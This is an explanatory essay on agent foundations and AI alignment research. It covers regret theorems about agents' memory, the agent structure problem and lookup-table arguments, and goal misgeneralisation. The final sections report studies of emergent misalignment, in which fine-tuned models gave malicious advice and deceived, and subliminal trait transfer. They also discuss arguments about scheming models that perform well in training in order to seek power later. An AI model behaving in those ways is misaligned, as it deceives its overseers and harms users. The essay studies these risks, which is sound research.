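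Nayebi derives further results by adding assumptions about the tests. If the tests fall into separate groups, with some about machines and others about the workshop gate, a robot with a low enough overall regret must keep the distinctions that matter within each group. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but the robot doesn't need a separate module for each group, since a single undivided memory could hold all the distinctions. The guarantee is weak for rare tests. If 1% of the tests are about the gate, an overall regret of 0.001 allows a regret of 0.1 on those tests.

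Suppose instead that the workshop has normal days and power-saving days. Reset usually works on normal days and usually fails on power-saving days, and the robot can't currently see which kind of day it is. The same test then has opposite answers on different days, so a robot with low regret must keep track of the kind of day. Nayebi compares such lasting internal variables to emotions, which influence behaviour across many tasks, but doesn't claim that the agent feels anything. The comparison goes beyond the theorem, which doesn't require a single variable that influences everything the robot does, as a mood would.

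In the last of these results, Nayebi proves that if two agents' regret on the same tests approaches zero, their memory states must correspond one-to-one, however differently each agent encodes them. This assumes that the tests cover every difference in the agents' clear-cut bets, and that neither memory contains any distinctions beyond those. The second assumption is unrealistic, and the result depends heavily on it. A robot that also remembered the colour of each machine would bet just as well, but its memory would no longer match the other robot's.

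### Not knowing which environment it is in

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that sees the current state but isn't told which of several environments it is in. In the paper's experiment, ForkWorld, the agent walks along a corridor to a fork and has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm, depending on its goal. In half of the episodes, the controls for up and down are swapped. The agent sees its position and its goal, but has to find out for itself whether the controls are swapped.

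It has been proved that if two environments require different actions in the same place, an agent that is close enough to optimal in both must arrive there with different memories. Suppose every good policy passes through that place, a wrong action there loses 1 point, and the agent scores 0.1 below the best possible on average in each environment. Ignoring discounting, it can take the wrong action at most 10% of the time. Its memories must therefore differ enough between the environments that someone who could read them could identify the environment at least 90% of the time.

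Yamin and colleagues trained each type of agent eight times. An agent with no memory succeeded in 19% of episodes, and one that could see its last three positions and the actions between them succeeded in 88%. Two agents with recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, succeeded in 75% and 78%.

The 19% success rate makes having no memory look more harmful than it is, because an agent that committed to one arm would succeed half the time. The memoryless agent often hesitated at the fork or went back into the corridor. Missing information also can't fully explain the recurrent agents' failures, since one that knew whether the controls were swapped still succeeded in only 78% of episodes.

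The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell from an agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. When the agents first reached the fork, the classifier was 48% accurate, no better than chance. After they had tried an arm and come back, it was 97% to 100% accurate for the agents with memory, but 50% accurate for the one without.

Yamin and colleagues' theorem concerns the moment when a near-optimal agent reaches the fork. In ForkWorld this is the first visit, because the best policy never has to come back. Nothing in the corridor reveals how the controls work, so an agent that must learn this for itself can't meet the theorem's condition on that visit. Yamin and colleagues count the later visits as support for the theorem, but the theorem doesn't cover them. The experiment does support the simpler idea that an agent must remember what it has discovered to use it.

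Their other theorem shows that if a memory contains good estimates for certain one-step goals, such as ending up just above the fork after pressing "up", one can decode from it how the environment responds to each action. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since enough of these estimates already amount to a local model. In the experiment, a decoder that read one recurrent agent's memory mispredicted the next position at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common position. Reading the memoryless agent's internal state gave no improvement over that baseline.

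### Distinctions that no task tests

Nayebi's theorems don't imply that an agent must remember what its goals never test. If a robot heard a grinding noise last night and no test depended on it, the robot would have no regret from forgetting the noise.

The same limit applies when the agent sees everything. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that imperfect agents can't keep their failure rate below a fixed bound as goals keep getting longer, at least if the agents are deterministic and respond only to the current state and goal. For example, a robot that is 99% as likely as the best possible robot to complete each step is only 37% as likely to complete 100 steps, and less than 1% as likely to complete 500. We therefore can't expect a real agent to meet the condition of Richens and colleagues for goals of unlimited depth.

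Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. When the agent does well on these goals, the probability implied by its choices must be nearly right. They also show how to construct, for a set of goals on which the agent does badly, a wrong model under which its behaviour looks competent.

In a maze with 625 positions, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door at places where its model had passed these tests. It often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed where the model had failed. To run the tests, an observer must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it, so the method is more useful for auditing an agent than for learning about the world from it.

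*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that an agent that can carry out a given set of intentions must have a partial model of its world. A robot arm that stacks blocks needs to predict what happens when it grasps a block within reach, but it may not need to predict what happens when it grasps at one across the room.

Conclusions about an agent's memory or model therefore depend on which tasks it does well. In Nayebi's theorems, the tests determine which differences the agent has to register, so they play part of the role that history plays in selected-effects theories, where past selection determines what a frog's signal represents. If the green light and the motor match in every test, a robot can have no regret without telling them apart. If some tests include broken lights and concern the motor, it may need to distinguish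 them.

The robot needn't have trained on these tests, but someone has to choose and weight them, and the theorems give no reason to prefer one choice to another. We could choose tasks like those the robot practised, or the tasks people will use it for, as Williams does when assigning functions to AI systems.

We can't tell from either choice what the robot is pursuing. A robot that pursues green lights could win every bet about motors, because it can know whether a motor works without wanting it to work.

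### What would have happened otherwise

Tests of this kind can't detect some distinctions, however many tests we include. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes predicting the effect of an action from counterfactual knowledge, which is knowing what would have happened on a particular occasion if one had acted differently. Nayebi shows that low regret on suitable goals can require an agent's policy to encode the effects of its actions, provided the agent's choices count as interventions, but doesn't generally require it to encode counterfactuals.

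Suppose a robot can try to restart a stalled machine by pressing reset or pulling a lever, and each control works on half of all stalled machines. In one workshop, half of the machines respond to both controls and the rest to neither. In another, half respond only to reset and half only to the lever. The robot gets one attempt per stall, and each stall is independent of the last. If it presses reset and the machine starts, the lever would also have worked in the first workshop but would have failed in the second.

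The robot can never try both controls on the same stall, so no bet about the result of its next action can distinguish the two workshops. It could bet perfectly in both without knowing what the lever would have done. To find out, it would need to know how the machines work, not just how often each control starts them. In a world without chance, the state and the action together determine the result, so an agent that knows the transitions can work out what the other action would have done.

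## Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like structure inside?

A robot that plans and a clerk with a rulebook can follow the same policy, so a theorem about policies alone cannot distinguish them. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question researchers call the agent structure problem. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* describes it as a conjecture, not yet formalised, that a system which behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one.

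In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) counts behaviour as agent-like if it makes the world turn out in a particular way that it otherwise wouldn't. His working idea of agent-like structure has three parts: a world model that improves as observations come in, a planning module that suggests actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values that determines which result the system prefers.

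The same distinction applies to ordinary programs. *Behavior versus structure*, from Dovetail's wiki, compares bubblesort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, with quicksort, which splits a list into smaller and larger items and then does the same to each part. Both sort every list correctly, so their behaviour is the same. But bubblesort needs about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items in random order, while quicksort needs about 25 million.

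### A machine with every conversation on tape

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that could hold any conversation lasting up to an hour. A team of programmers writes down every such conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the person's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it always replies sensibly.

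Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His moves are brilliant, but we would stop thinking him a genius once we knew his method. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that Block's argument is unsound because what matters is the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

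Block would count Martians as intelligent even if they processed information quite differently from people. He excludes only processing as simple as his machine's. He adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, so his verdict depends on the machine's present structure, not on its origin.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. This gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence.

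That reply is less helpful for the agent structure problem, because the problem is about systems that could exist. Suppose a robot receives one of ten possible observations at each of twenty steps. A table with a row for every sequence of twenty observations needs 10²⁰ rows. At one byte per row, the table would take up 100 million terabytes, and each further step would multiply this by ten. A program that plans could handle the extra steps without getting any longer.

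We could therefore require a system to behave well without this kind of explosive growth. Daniel Dennett suggested a similar amendment to Block, who replied that adding a condition on what happens inside concedes his point. Block also described a computer that simulates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in their body. It could run for another year by solving the same equations for longer, without needing a bigger table. Block thinks this computer is arguably unintelligent too, but admits his case is incomplete.

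Even if he is right, the simulator is a poor counterexample to the agent structure conjecture. The person it simulates has a model of the world and makes plans, and the simulation has to reproduce the effects of both. The simulator would also respond to a new situation as the person would, while a table could do so only if it had a row for that situation.

### Looking for the agent elsewhere

Garrabrant didn't think a giant lookup table directly refuted his conjecture, because using an agent-like architecture might be the only way to find a table that behaves well. In a longer version of the conjecture, he proposed that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history or in the process that brought it to our attention.

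If someone who understood the workshop planned every entry in the clerk's rulebook, the missing agent could be in the program's history. The clause about attention covers a different case, in which nobody planned the rulebook. A very short program could print every possible rulebook of a given length, and a few of them would work perfectly. But to pick out those few, we would have to compare how well the rulebooks work, and that might require a planner.

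People had suggested something similar about conversation machines. In a mailing-list message quoted by Leitl (1997), a contributor called Hal proposed that a lookup table is only a conduit to the person or program that created it, and that the mind is in that creator. Block had compared his machine to a two-way radio, but noted that its programmers, unlike the person who thinks of an answer at the other end of a radio, never hear the question. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that any fair version of the example must not rely on sentient beings who act out responses to all possible inputs. This rule excludes Block's team of programmers.

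Garrabrant's mention of causal history makes the historical approach relevant again to what seemed to be a question about present structure. Suppose three robots look up their actions in identical rulebooks. A planner wrote the first rulebook, a training procedure produced the second, and a storm blew the pages of the third into the right order. None of the robots contains a planner. Under the conjecture, we would look for one in their histories, but the third robot's history doesn't contain one either.

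The clause about attention might still cover the storm's rulebook. If there are ten possible actions and only one is right in each row, a random table with 100 rows has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of being entirely correct. Anyone who had such a table probably searched for it or copied it from someone who did. But if they were just lucky, there would be no agent in any of the three places, so the conjecture can hold at most with high probability.

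Living things are a harder case. A bacterium that swims towards food steers its surroundings better than chance, and natural selection produced it. Bacterial DNA reflects past environments, and selection filters many variants, but nothing in the process predicts what a variant will do. If we count natural selection as agent-like architecture, the conjecture becomes much weaker, because nearly any trial-and-error process will qualify. If we don't, bacteria may be a counterexample.

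The longer conjecture is also less useful for prediction. If someone rearranged the workshop, a planner who wrote the rulebook could adapt, but the clerk would have only the rulebook to follow.

### Filtering by performance

John Wentworth's selection theorems concern what survives selection for performance in a broad class of environments. They are a compromise between ignoring a system's history and studying it in full, because the only part of the history we need to know is what was selected for.

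One of Wentworth's examples is the Kelly criterion, a result about gambling. Suppose gamblers can bet repeatedly at even odds on a coin that lands in their favour 60% of the time. Someone who stakes half their money each time increases its expected value by 10% per bet. But in a typical run of six wins and four losses, their money is multiplied by

1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴ = 0.71,

so they lose 29% of it. Staking a fifth each time would multiply it by 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ = 1.22, and no other fixed share grows faster in the long run. If a casino let only the richest gamblers stay after thousands of bets, nearly all of them would be people who staked about a fifth.

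A gambler maximising the expected logarithm of their money would bet the same way. We can predict the survivors' bets without knowing whether they learned their strategy, inherited it or picked it at random. But we can't tell from their bets whether any of them calculates logarithms, because the rule "always bet a fifth" produces the same bets.

Wentworth hopes for theorems that reveal more about what is inside an agent, such as what kind of data structure represents a goal. In *Selection Theorems*, he doesn't expect a single result to answer every such question. For example, the argument that agents with internal states can behave like committees concerns their goals but reveals very little about their world models or internal architecture.

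In 2022 Wentworth stated his own version of Garrabrant's question. He wants a proof that a system very probably contains a world model and a search process if it robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of possible states. Robustness matters because a virus can make people cough on every continent without planning anything. But a vaccine can stop it, and an individual virus can't look for another way to make them cough.

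Wentworth would give no credit for a proof that shows only that a system behaves as if it had a model, which rules out the good regulator theorem and the standard utility theorems. He also requires a search process to be a largely separate part of the system that receives a problem, returns a plan, and affects the rest of the system only through that exchange.

### Altair's formal sketch

Altair worked on the problem with a team of six, and his 2024 post sets out what a theorem would need:

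1. A class of environments.
2. A class of policies, described in enough detail to show how they work as well as what they do.
3. A measure of performance across all the environments after T steps. Let ε be how far a policy falls short of the ideal.
4. A limit L on the length of a policy's description.
5. A measure S of agent structure, which is 1 for an ideal agent and perhaps 0 for a lookup table.

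The hope is to find a function f such that

S(π) ≥ f(T, ε, L)

for every policy π that passes the filter. If we knew how long a neural network had run, how well it had performed and how many parameters it had, we could then calculate the least agent structure it could have. The inequality is trivially true if f is always zero. Altair would like f to approach 1 as T grows, ε shrinks and L falls towards the length of an ideal agent's description.

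The environments have to be varied, because simple ones don't require an agent. For instance, a robot can always find the exit of a maze without loops by following the left-hand wall.

The length limit is meant to exclude lookup tables. Suppose there are ten possible observations and ten possible actions. A complete table can store the action for each sequence of observations so far as one digit, which takes 1,111,110 digits for six steps and 11,111,110 for seven. A limit of two million digits would allow the six-step table but exclude the seven-step one. The limit can't be lower than the length of an ideal agent's description, or it might exclude every policy that performs well.

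Altair measures the shortfall from ideal performance for a similar reason. In a fixed number of steps, a policy can produce only finitely many sequences of actions, so only finitely many scores are possible. If we kept raising the required score, we would eventually exclude even the best policy.

It isn't obvious how long a lookup table has to be. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* considers a box that has answered 100 questions, where each question and each answer is a billion bits long. A table that lists them all needs at least 200 billion bits. Compression could shorten it, but with enough compression it would no longer be a table. A short description also doesn't guarantee that a system plans, as the wall-following robot shows.

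Altair writes that this isn't even a conjecture, because a conjecture has to be definitely true or false, and he hasn't defined most of the objects in it. The most important one he hasn't defined is the measure of agent structure. He also allows that some policies might perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure, and says he would find a proof of this equally exciting.

### Ruling out lookup tables

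Progress has been slow. In his *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair writes that the first three months led to no papers and only small original results. Nayebi's theorems about memory do constrain what is inside an agent, and he expects similar forms of organisation to emerge in different architectures as AI systems become more capable. But a clerk who keeps a log of past observations and looks up each entry in a rulebook could have all the memory these theorems require.

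In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (2026), Winter Cross, a Dovetail fellow, proves a result that rules out lookup tables. In any single finite environment, a large enough table can perform as close to optimally as we like, so no performance requirement there would exclude all tables. Cross instead considers a series of ever larger environments, each containing the previous one and its goals. One policy is more robust than another if its total success grows faster as the environments grow.

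Suppose the environment is a row of separate rooms, and a robot must turn left and then right to leave each one. A robot that always turns the same way never leaves. A robot with a table that covers 50 rooms can leave those 50, but in any other room it repeats one default action and gets stuck. It can't leave more than 50 rooms no matter how many are added, whereas a robot that alternates between left and right can leave them all.

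Cross proves this in general. A finite table can list only finitely many combinations of goal and starting state. For all the others, the policy takes its default action throughout, so its performance can't grow faster than that of a policy that always takes this action. Any policy that is more robust than every such default policy is therefore not a lookup table.

Cross assumes that policies are finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states that read their input one symbol at a time. If a policy isn't a table, at least two of its actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. A finite automaton can produce this behaviour only by looping through its states. Cross concludes that it must contain at least two loops that sort inputs into actions, although a single loop that passes through two states with different actions would also be enough.

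This proves that robust behaviour requires some internal structure, but not much. The robot that alternates between left and right has the required loop but no model or plan. Cross acknowledges that the result falls well short of showing agent structure, and suggests extending it to more powerful machines or adding assumptions about the environment that would force a policy to contain something like a world model or a search process.

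### What counts as structure?

Such extensions would need a definition of agent structure, and it is easy to choose one that settles the question in advance. Garrabrant pointed out that the conjecture becomes trivially true if we define agent-like behaviour as behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce. A loose definition of structure also makes it trivial. If a system only has to contain information about the world and act on it, bacteria and lookup tables qualify, because evolution or a programmer can build in the information.

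Strict definitions of agent-like structure can exclude systems that seem to plan. Suppose a program starts with a rough plan and repeatedly improves it by testing it against a new batch of candidate world models, which it then discards. It may arrive at the same plan as a program that first builds the best model it can and then searches. But its memory would contain no model representing its overall beliefs, and it might be hard to separate the code that does the modelling from the code that does the planning. The first program would generally need more computation than the second, so a theorem might still show that the most efficient programs keep modelling and planning separate.

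It can also be unclear how much of the world to inspect for agent-like structure. Suppose a computer sends out simple robots every day to collect scrap metal, then makes the next day's robots resemble the most successful ones. The robots don't plan, and it is hard to find a world model anywhere in the system. Suppose engineers then speed up the improvement by training a program to predict how well a new design will do and searching for the design with the best prediction. The faster system does the same job but has an obvious model and search process, so whether we find agent structure may depend on how quickly the system has to improve.

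We also can't always tell by inspecting a program whether it will behave like an agent. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose a procedure could always recognise agent-like behaviour. We could give it a program that first runs another program, X, and behaves like an agent only after X finishes. The procedure would then tell us whether X finishes, but Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for every program.

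Agent-like behaviour therefore can't correspond exactly to a structure that we can always recognise in a program's code, because checking for the structure would tell us whether the program behaves like an agent. Garrabrant thought his question might conflict with the spirit of this theorem, but hoped that a probabilistic version of the question that included causal history could avoid the problem.

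The theorem seems to be a smaller problem for the conjecture than the difficulty of defining structure. It applies to arbitrary programs with unlimited memory, and Wentworth objects that real agents and environments aren't arbitrary programs. It doesn't apply to Cross's finite automata, for example, because a procedure can always determine whether two of them give the same outputs. The conjecture could also be true in only one direction, so that every system with agent-like behaviour has a certain structure, but some systems with that structure behave differently.

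### Artefacts and their constructors

Some people who support Wentworth's programme doubt that it should be about agents. Optimisation produces quicksort as well as people, and it isn't clear that the most important AI systems will have goals and plans of their own. Language models are the usual example, and one post listed under LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* describes them as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits.

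The alternative is to study artefacts and their constructors. A constructor is an optimisation process, such as natural selection, human design or the training of a neural network, and an artefact is anything it produces. We could ask what kinds of artefact a given objective selects for, or which objectives could have led to a given artefact. The lower bound on the number of comparisons needed to sort a list is an existing result about artefacts rather than agents.

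This proposal makes a system's origin part of the subject. It doesn't cover the robot assembled by a storm, unless the storm counts as a constructor, but it suits trained artefacts well. The agent structure problem remains. We would still want to know which objectives lead constructors to produce artefacts that plan, because a sorting program and a planner pose very different risks.

### Situations nobody has tested

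*Behavior versus structure* argues that agent structure is what makes a system dangerous, because a system that behaves like an agent on some inputs may not do so on others, while one with agent-like structure will behave like an agent more generally. We only ever observe a small part of a real system's behaviour. If we knew what it would do in every possible situation, we wouldn't need to inspect its structure to predict its behaviour. For example, we know that Block's machine will reply as sensibly as a person to anything we type until the hour is up, so we don't need to know its structure to predict that its replies will be sensible during that time.

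Suppose a table robot and a planning robot have both performed perfectly in 100 workshops, and we move them to one where a locked cabinet blocks the way to the broken machine. The table robot has no row for this and takes its default action. The planning robot may look for the key, push the cabinet aside or cut through the wall. *Agents are dangerous* makes the general claim that if a system has a general-purpose search process, only its world model limits what it can optimise. It adds that the effect of only approximate agent structure is very unclear, and this is the case that matters most for trained systems.

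Agent-like structure doesn't guarantee success in a new situation. A planner can still fail if, for instance, its model wrongly represents the cabinet as too heavy to move. But if we could read the model, we could predict this mistake as well.

Dovetail thinks either answer would be useful. If the conjecture is mostly true, we could use a system's performance to estimate how much agent structure it must have, without examining its internals. If it is false, there could be systems that perform reliably in many environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects these to be less dangerous. They could still do harm, since a rulebook can contain harmful instructions, but they wouldn't invent new ways of doing harm.

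A lower bound on agent structure wouldn't reveal what a system is trying to achieve. Altair notes that a policy can score well on one utility function while trying to increase a different but sufficiently similar one. The robot that pursues working machines and the robot that pursues green lights could have equally good models and planners, and therefore the same amount of agent structure.

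## Does training history change what a model pursues when its performance is the same?

Training records may help us tell a robot that pursues working machines from one that pursues green lights. But there is a simple argument that a system's history adds nothing to its present make-up. A trained neural network consists of its weights and fixed rules for combining them with an input. Once the weights are frozen, they and the input determine how likely each possible output is. A copy on another computer would behave the same way, although nobody trained it, and so would a network that got the same weights by chance from a random number generator. If we knew the weights and could work out their consequences, learning about the network's past could not improve our predictions.

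Belrose and Pope (2024) similarly hold, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation, because any other change would make no practical difference. Butlin could deny that the three networks share a goal, but would still predict the same behaviour from each.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to identical networks. Two networks that perform equally well in training can have different weights and behave differently in new situations. Engineers can print out every weight, but nobody can work out from billions of them what a network will do in every situation. Similarly, a patient's present body determines how they will react to penicillin, but a doctor asks how they reacted last time because that is easier to find out.

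### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known early experiment on this problem used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs from left to right, dodges enemies and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that received a reward only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

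Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded. To rule out incompetence, they require the agent's behaviour to be more probable for an agent than for a device, as Orseau and colleagues define those terms.

They also trained agents with the coin placed at random in just 2% of the levels, and these agents were much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere within only the last 20% of the level could still find them anywhere in the test.

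Suppose one agent had the original training and another saw some randomly placed coins. Both do well on ordinary levels, so their scores there don't show which one will run past a coin in the middle, but we can make a good guess from their training records.

The records are less helpful for predicting what an agent will pursue instead of the coin. The original agents might have learned to move right or to look for the wall behind the coin, and Langosco and colleagues needed further tests to show that moving right was the better description. In another experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had favoured colour and shape equally, so something else about the network or its training must have favoured colour. Researchers call this an inductive bias, a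 tendency to favour one solution over another that fits the training data equally well.

An agent can also come to overvalue something that was only a means to reward in training. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the extra keys.

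### The same code for a different purpose

In a language model's training data, the request before an answer can matter as well as the answer itself. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing insecure code that users hadn't asked for. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) lists malicious advice and deception among the results, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effects were strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

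In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but had users request it for teaching purposes. This removed most of the broad misalignment seen in the first group of models, so the code itself can't explain it. One explanation is that a model can fit the original data by becoming more like someone who wants to harm users, whereas a helpful teacher would give the same answers in the control. *Follow the Gradient* cites evidence that the broad change is also more stable than a narrow one and fits the training data better.

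The control reduces misalignment by different amounts in different studies. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites one study in which models trained on the teaching version were still significantly more misaligned than the original models. In the paper's own ratings, neither version was consistently worse. The paper also cites a replication that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly the largest, so what a model learns from the same data depends heavily on the model.

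This is also an imperfect case of equal performance, because the two groups learned to write insecure code in response to different requests. They might perform differently on a test that included both kinds of request.

### Changing only the training prompt

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, changed the request more systematically. They took a set of short maths problems and rewrote the answers in Spanish, all in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers used both Spanish and capitals, even in unrelated conversations. They then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for the test. This time the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model still often used Spanish but not capitals.

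They suggest that the instruction leaves training with less to change. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. Training reduces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. With the instruction, the model is already almost certain to use Spanish, so training does little to make it use Spanish everywhere. The instruction doesn't make capitals likely, so the model still has to learn to use them.

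The same method works on emergent misalignment. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples, the model still learned to write insecure code but was much less misaligned elsewhere. An instruction that described the code as often containing a subtle error also reduced this misalignment. A placebo with similar wording but no mention of errors did not reduce it, so the effect depends on the instruction's meaning.

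Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that an instruction's effect on training depends on how strongly it brings out the trait before training. In one test, where training encouraged answers that were both playful and brief, asking for brevity during training preserved nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. The dependence on bringing out the trait makes the method harder to use for harmful traits. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that models often didn't misbehave when instructed to, perhaps because they refused.

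An inoculated model may also keep the trait in some situations. Tan and colleagues found that instructions such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models, although these instructions were not used in training and contained no other harmful request. Models trained on the teaching version of the code behaved similarly. A model like this could pass the same ordinary tests as one that was never trained on the insecure code, but someone who had read its training record would know which further instructions to try.

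### Traits that pass through numbers

To predict a model's traits, we sometimes need to know which model generated its training data, as well as what the data contains. In subliminal learning (Cloud et al., 2025), a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates sequences of numbers. Researchers discard anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student often develops the same preference, although its training data never mentioned owls.

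Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the models' shared starting point. Suppose that in some network, raising one weight makes the model more likely both to name owls and to write the number 7. If engineers raise this weight to make the teacher prefer owls, the teacher will also write more 7s. If a student starts as the same network, training it to write more 7s can raise the same weight, and it will then prefer owls too. In a different network, the weights that affect 7s might not affect how often the model names owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which the student learns a pattern of internal activity that pushes it towards the trait, and part of this pattern is specific to the model.

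Early experiments suggested that traits passed only between models built from the same starting model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found this pattern for letter counting. In one version of the experiment, a student based on the teacher's own model improved by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8% accuracy. A student based on another model reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it could reach 80.9% if researchers taught it the skill directly.

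Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*) have since shown that a shared start isn't necessary for subliminal learning but can make a large difference. They used small language models that differed in their initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. In each run they measured how much training on the numbers increased a student's preference for an animal, and they counted how often that preference was higher than every control student's.

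| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In a second family of models, the increase was 9.6 points for identical models and 2.1 to 3.4 points for the others. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of its numbers, sharing a starting point with the teacher gave them no consistent advantage.

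The method of fine-tuning matters too. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the same number of sequences from a teacher model that loved cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time if all its weights could change freely, and 87% of the time if it could change only through a very small add-on called a rank-1 adapter. Feng and colleagues found that the effect also occurs without such adapters if there is enough data, and Tang and colleagues observed it without them too. These findings contradict the conclusion of Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, that the effect depends on adapters.

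Nief and colleagues also found that the trait may appear only in familiar conditions. One of their student models mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same general instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none.

Tang and colleagues also give an example of models that showed similar preferences when tested but differed in how much of a preference they passed on to other models, depending on their training documents. They fine-tuned teachers to love bears, using documents that expressed this preference either at the beginning or at the end. Both kinds of teacher preferred bears about equally, but those trained on documents with the preference at the beginning passed on much less of it.

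This doesn't refute the argument about identical networks, because the two kinds of teacher had different weights. Starting from the same weights matters because it affects the weights that teacher and student have now. If a random number generator happened to produce the student's initial weights, that network would learn the same thing from the same fine-tuning on the same numbers.

### Counting the systems that training could have produced

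Researchers can rerun a small experiment with a different coin or prompt, but they can't do this with systems that don't exist yet. Some arguments about those systems rely instead on trying to count the systems that training could produce. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) applies this approach to schemers, models that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later.

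Suppose engineers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming will do well only if its goal is closely related to coins or to the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because performing well now might help it achieve that goal later. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore perform well, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Like the theorems about power-seeking, this argument depends on a distribution over goals.

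Carlsmith has doubts about the inference. Someone whose town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one may still usually eat Mexican food because he prefers it. Carlsmith adds that even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, 100 training steps would be enough to overcome those odds if each could halve the remaining possibilities, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument: since many goals could lead to scheming, we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to think that training avoids it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation and is trained with standard methods on varied, long tasks.

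Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They cite a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples. There are 100 million possible sums, and the number of functions that give the right answers on those 992 examples has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions get most other sums wrong, but the network learned to add.

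Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their training examples but do no better than chance on new ones. Many of these networks were close to the one that ordinary training found, which was 98.5% accurate. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't infer which kind of network training will produce from which kind is most numerous, and they put the probability of scheming arising by itself at perhaps 0.1%.

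In the comments on their essay, Evan Hubinger and others replied that we should count settings of the weights instead of functions. Suppose a network's weights have 20 bits in total, and a rule that takes k bits to specify leaves 20 − k bits free. Then 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings implement a 5-bit rule, but only 2⁵ = 32 implement a 15-bit rule, so it would take 1,024 15-bit rules to cover as many settings as one 5-bit rule. Counting settings favours simple rules like addition, so it doesn't predict that networks will fail to learn arithmetic.

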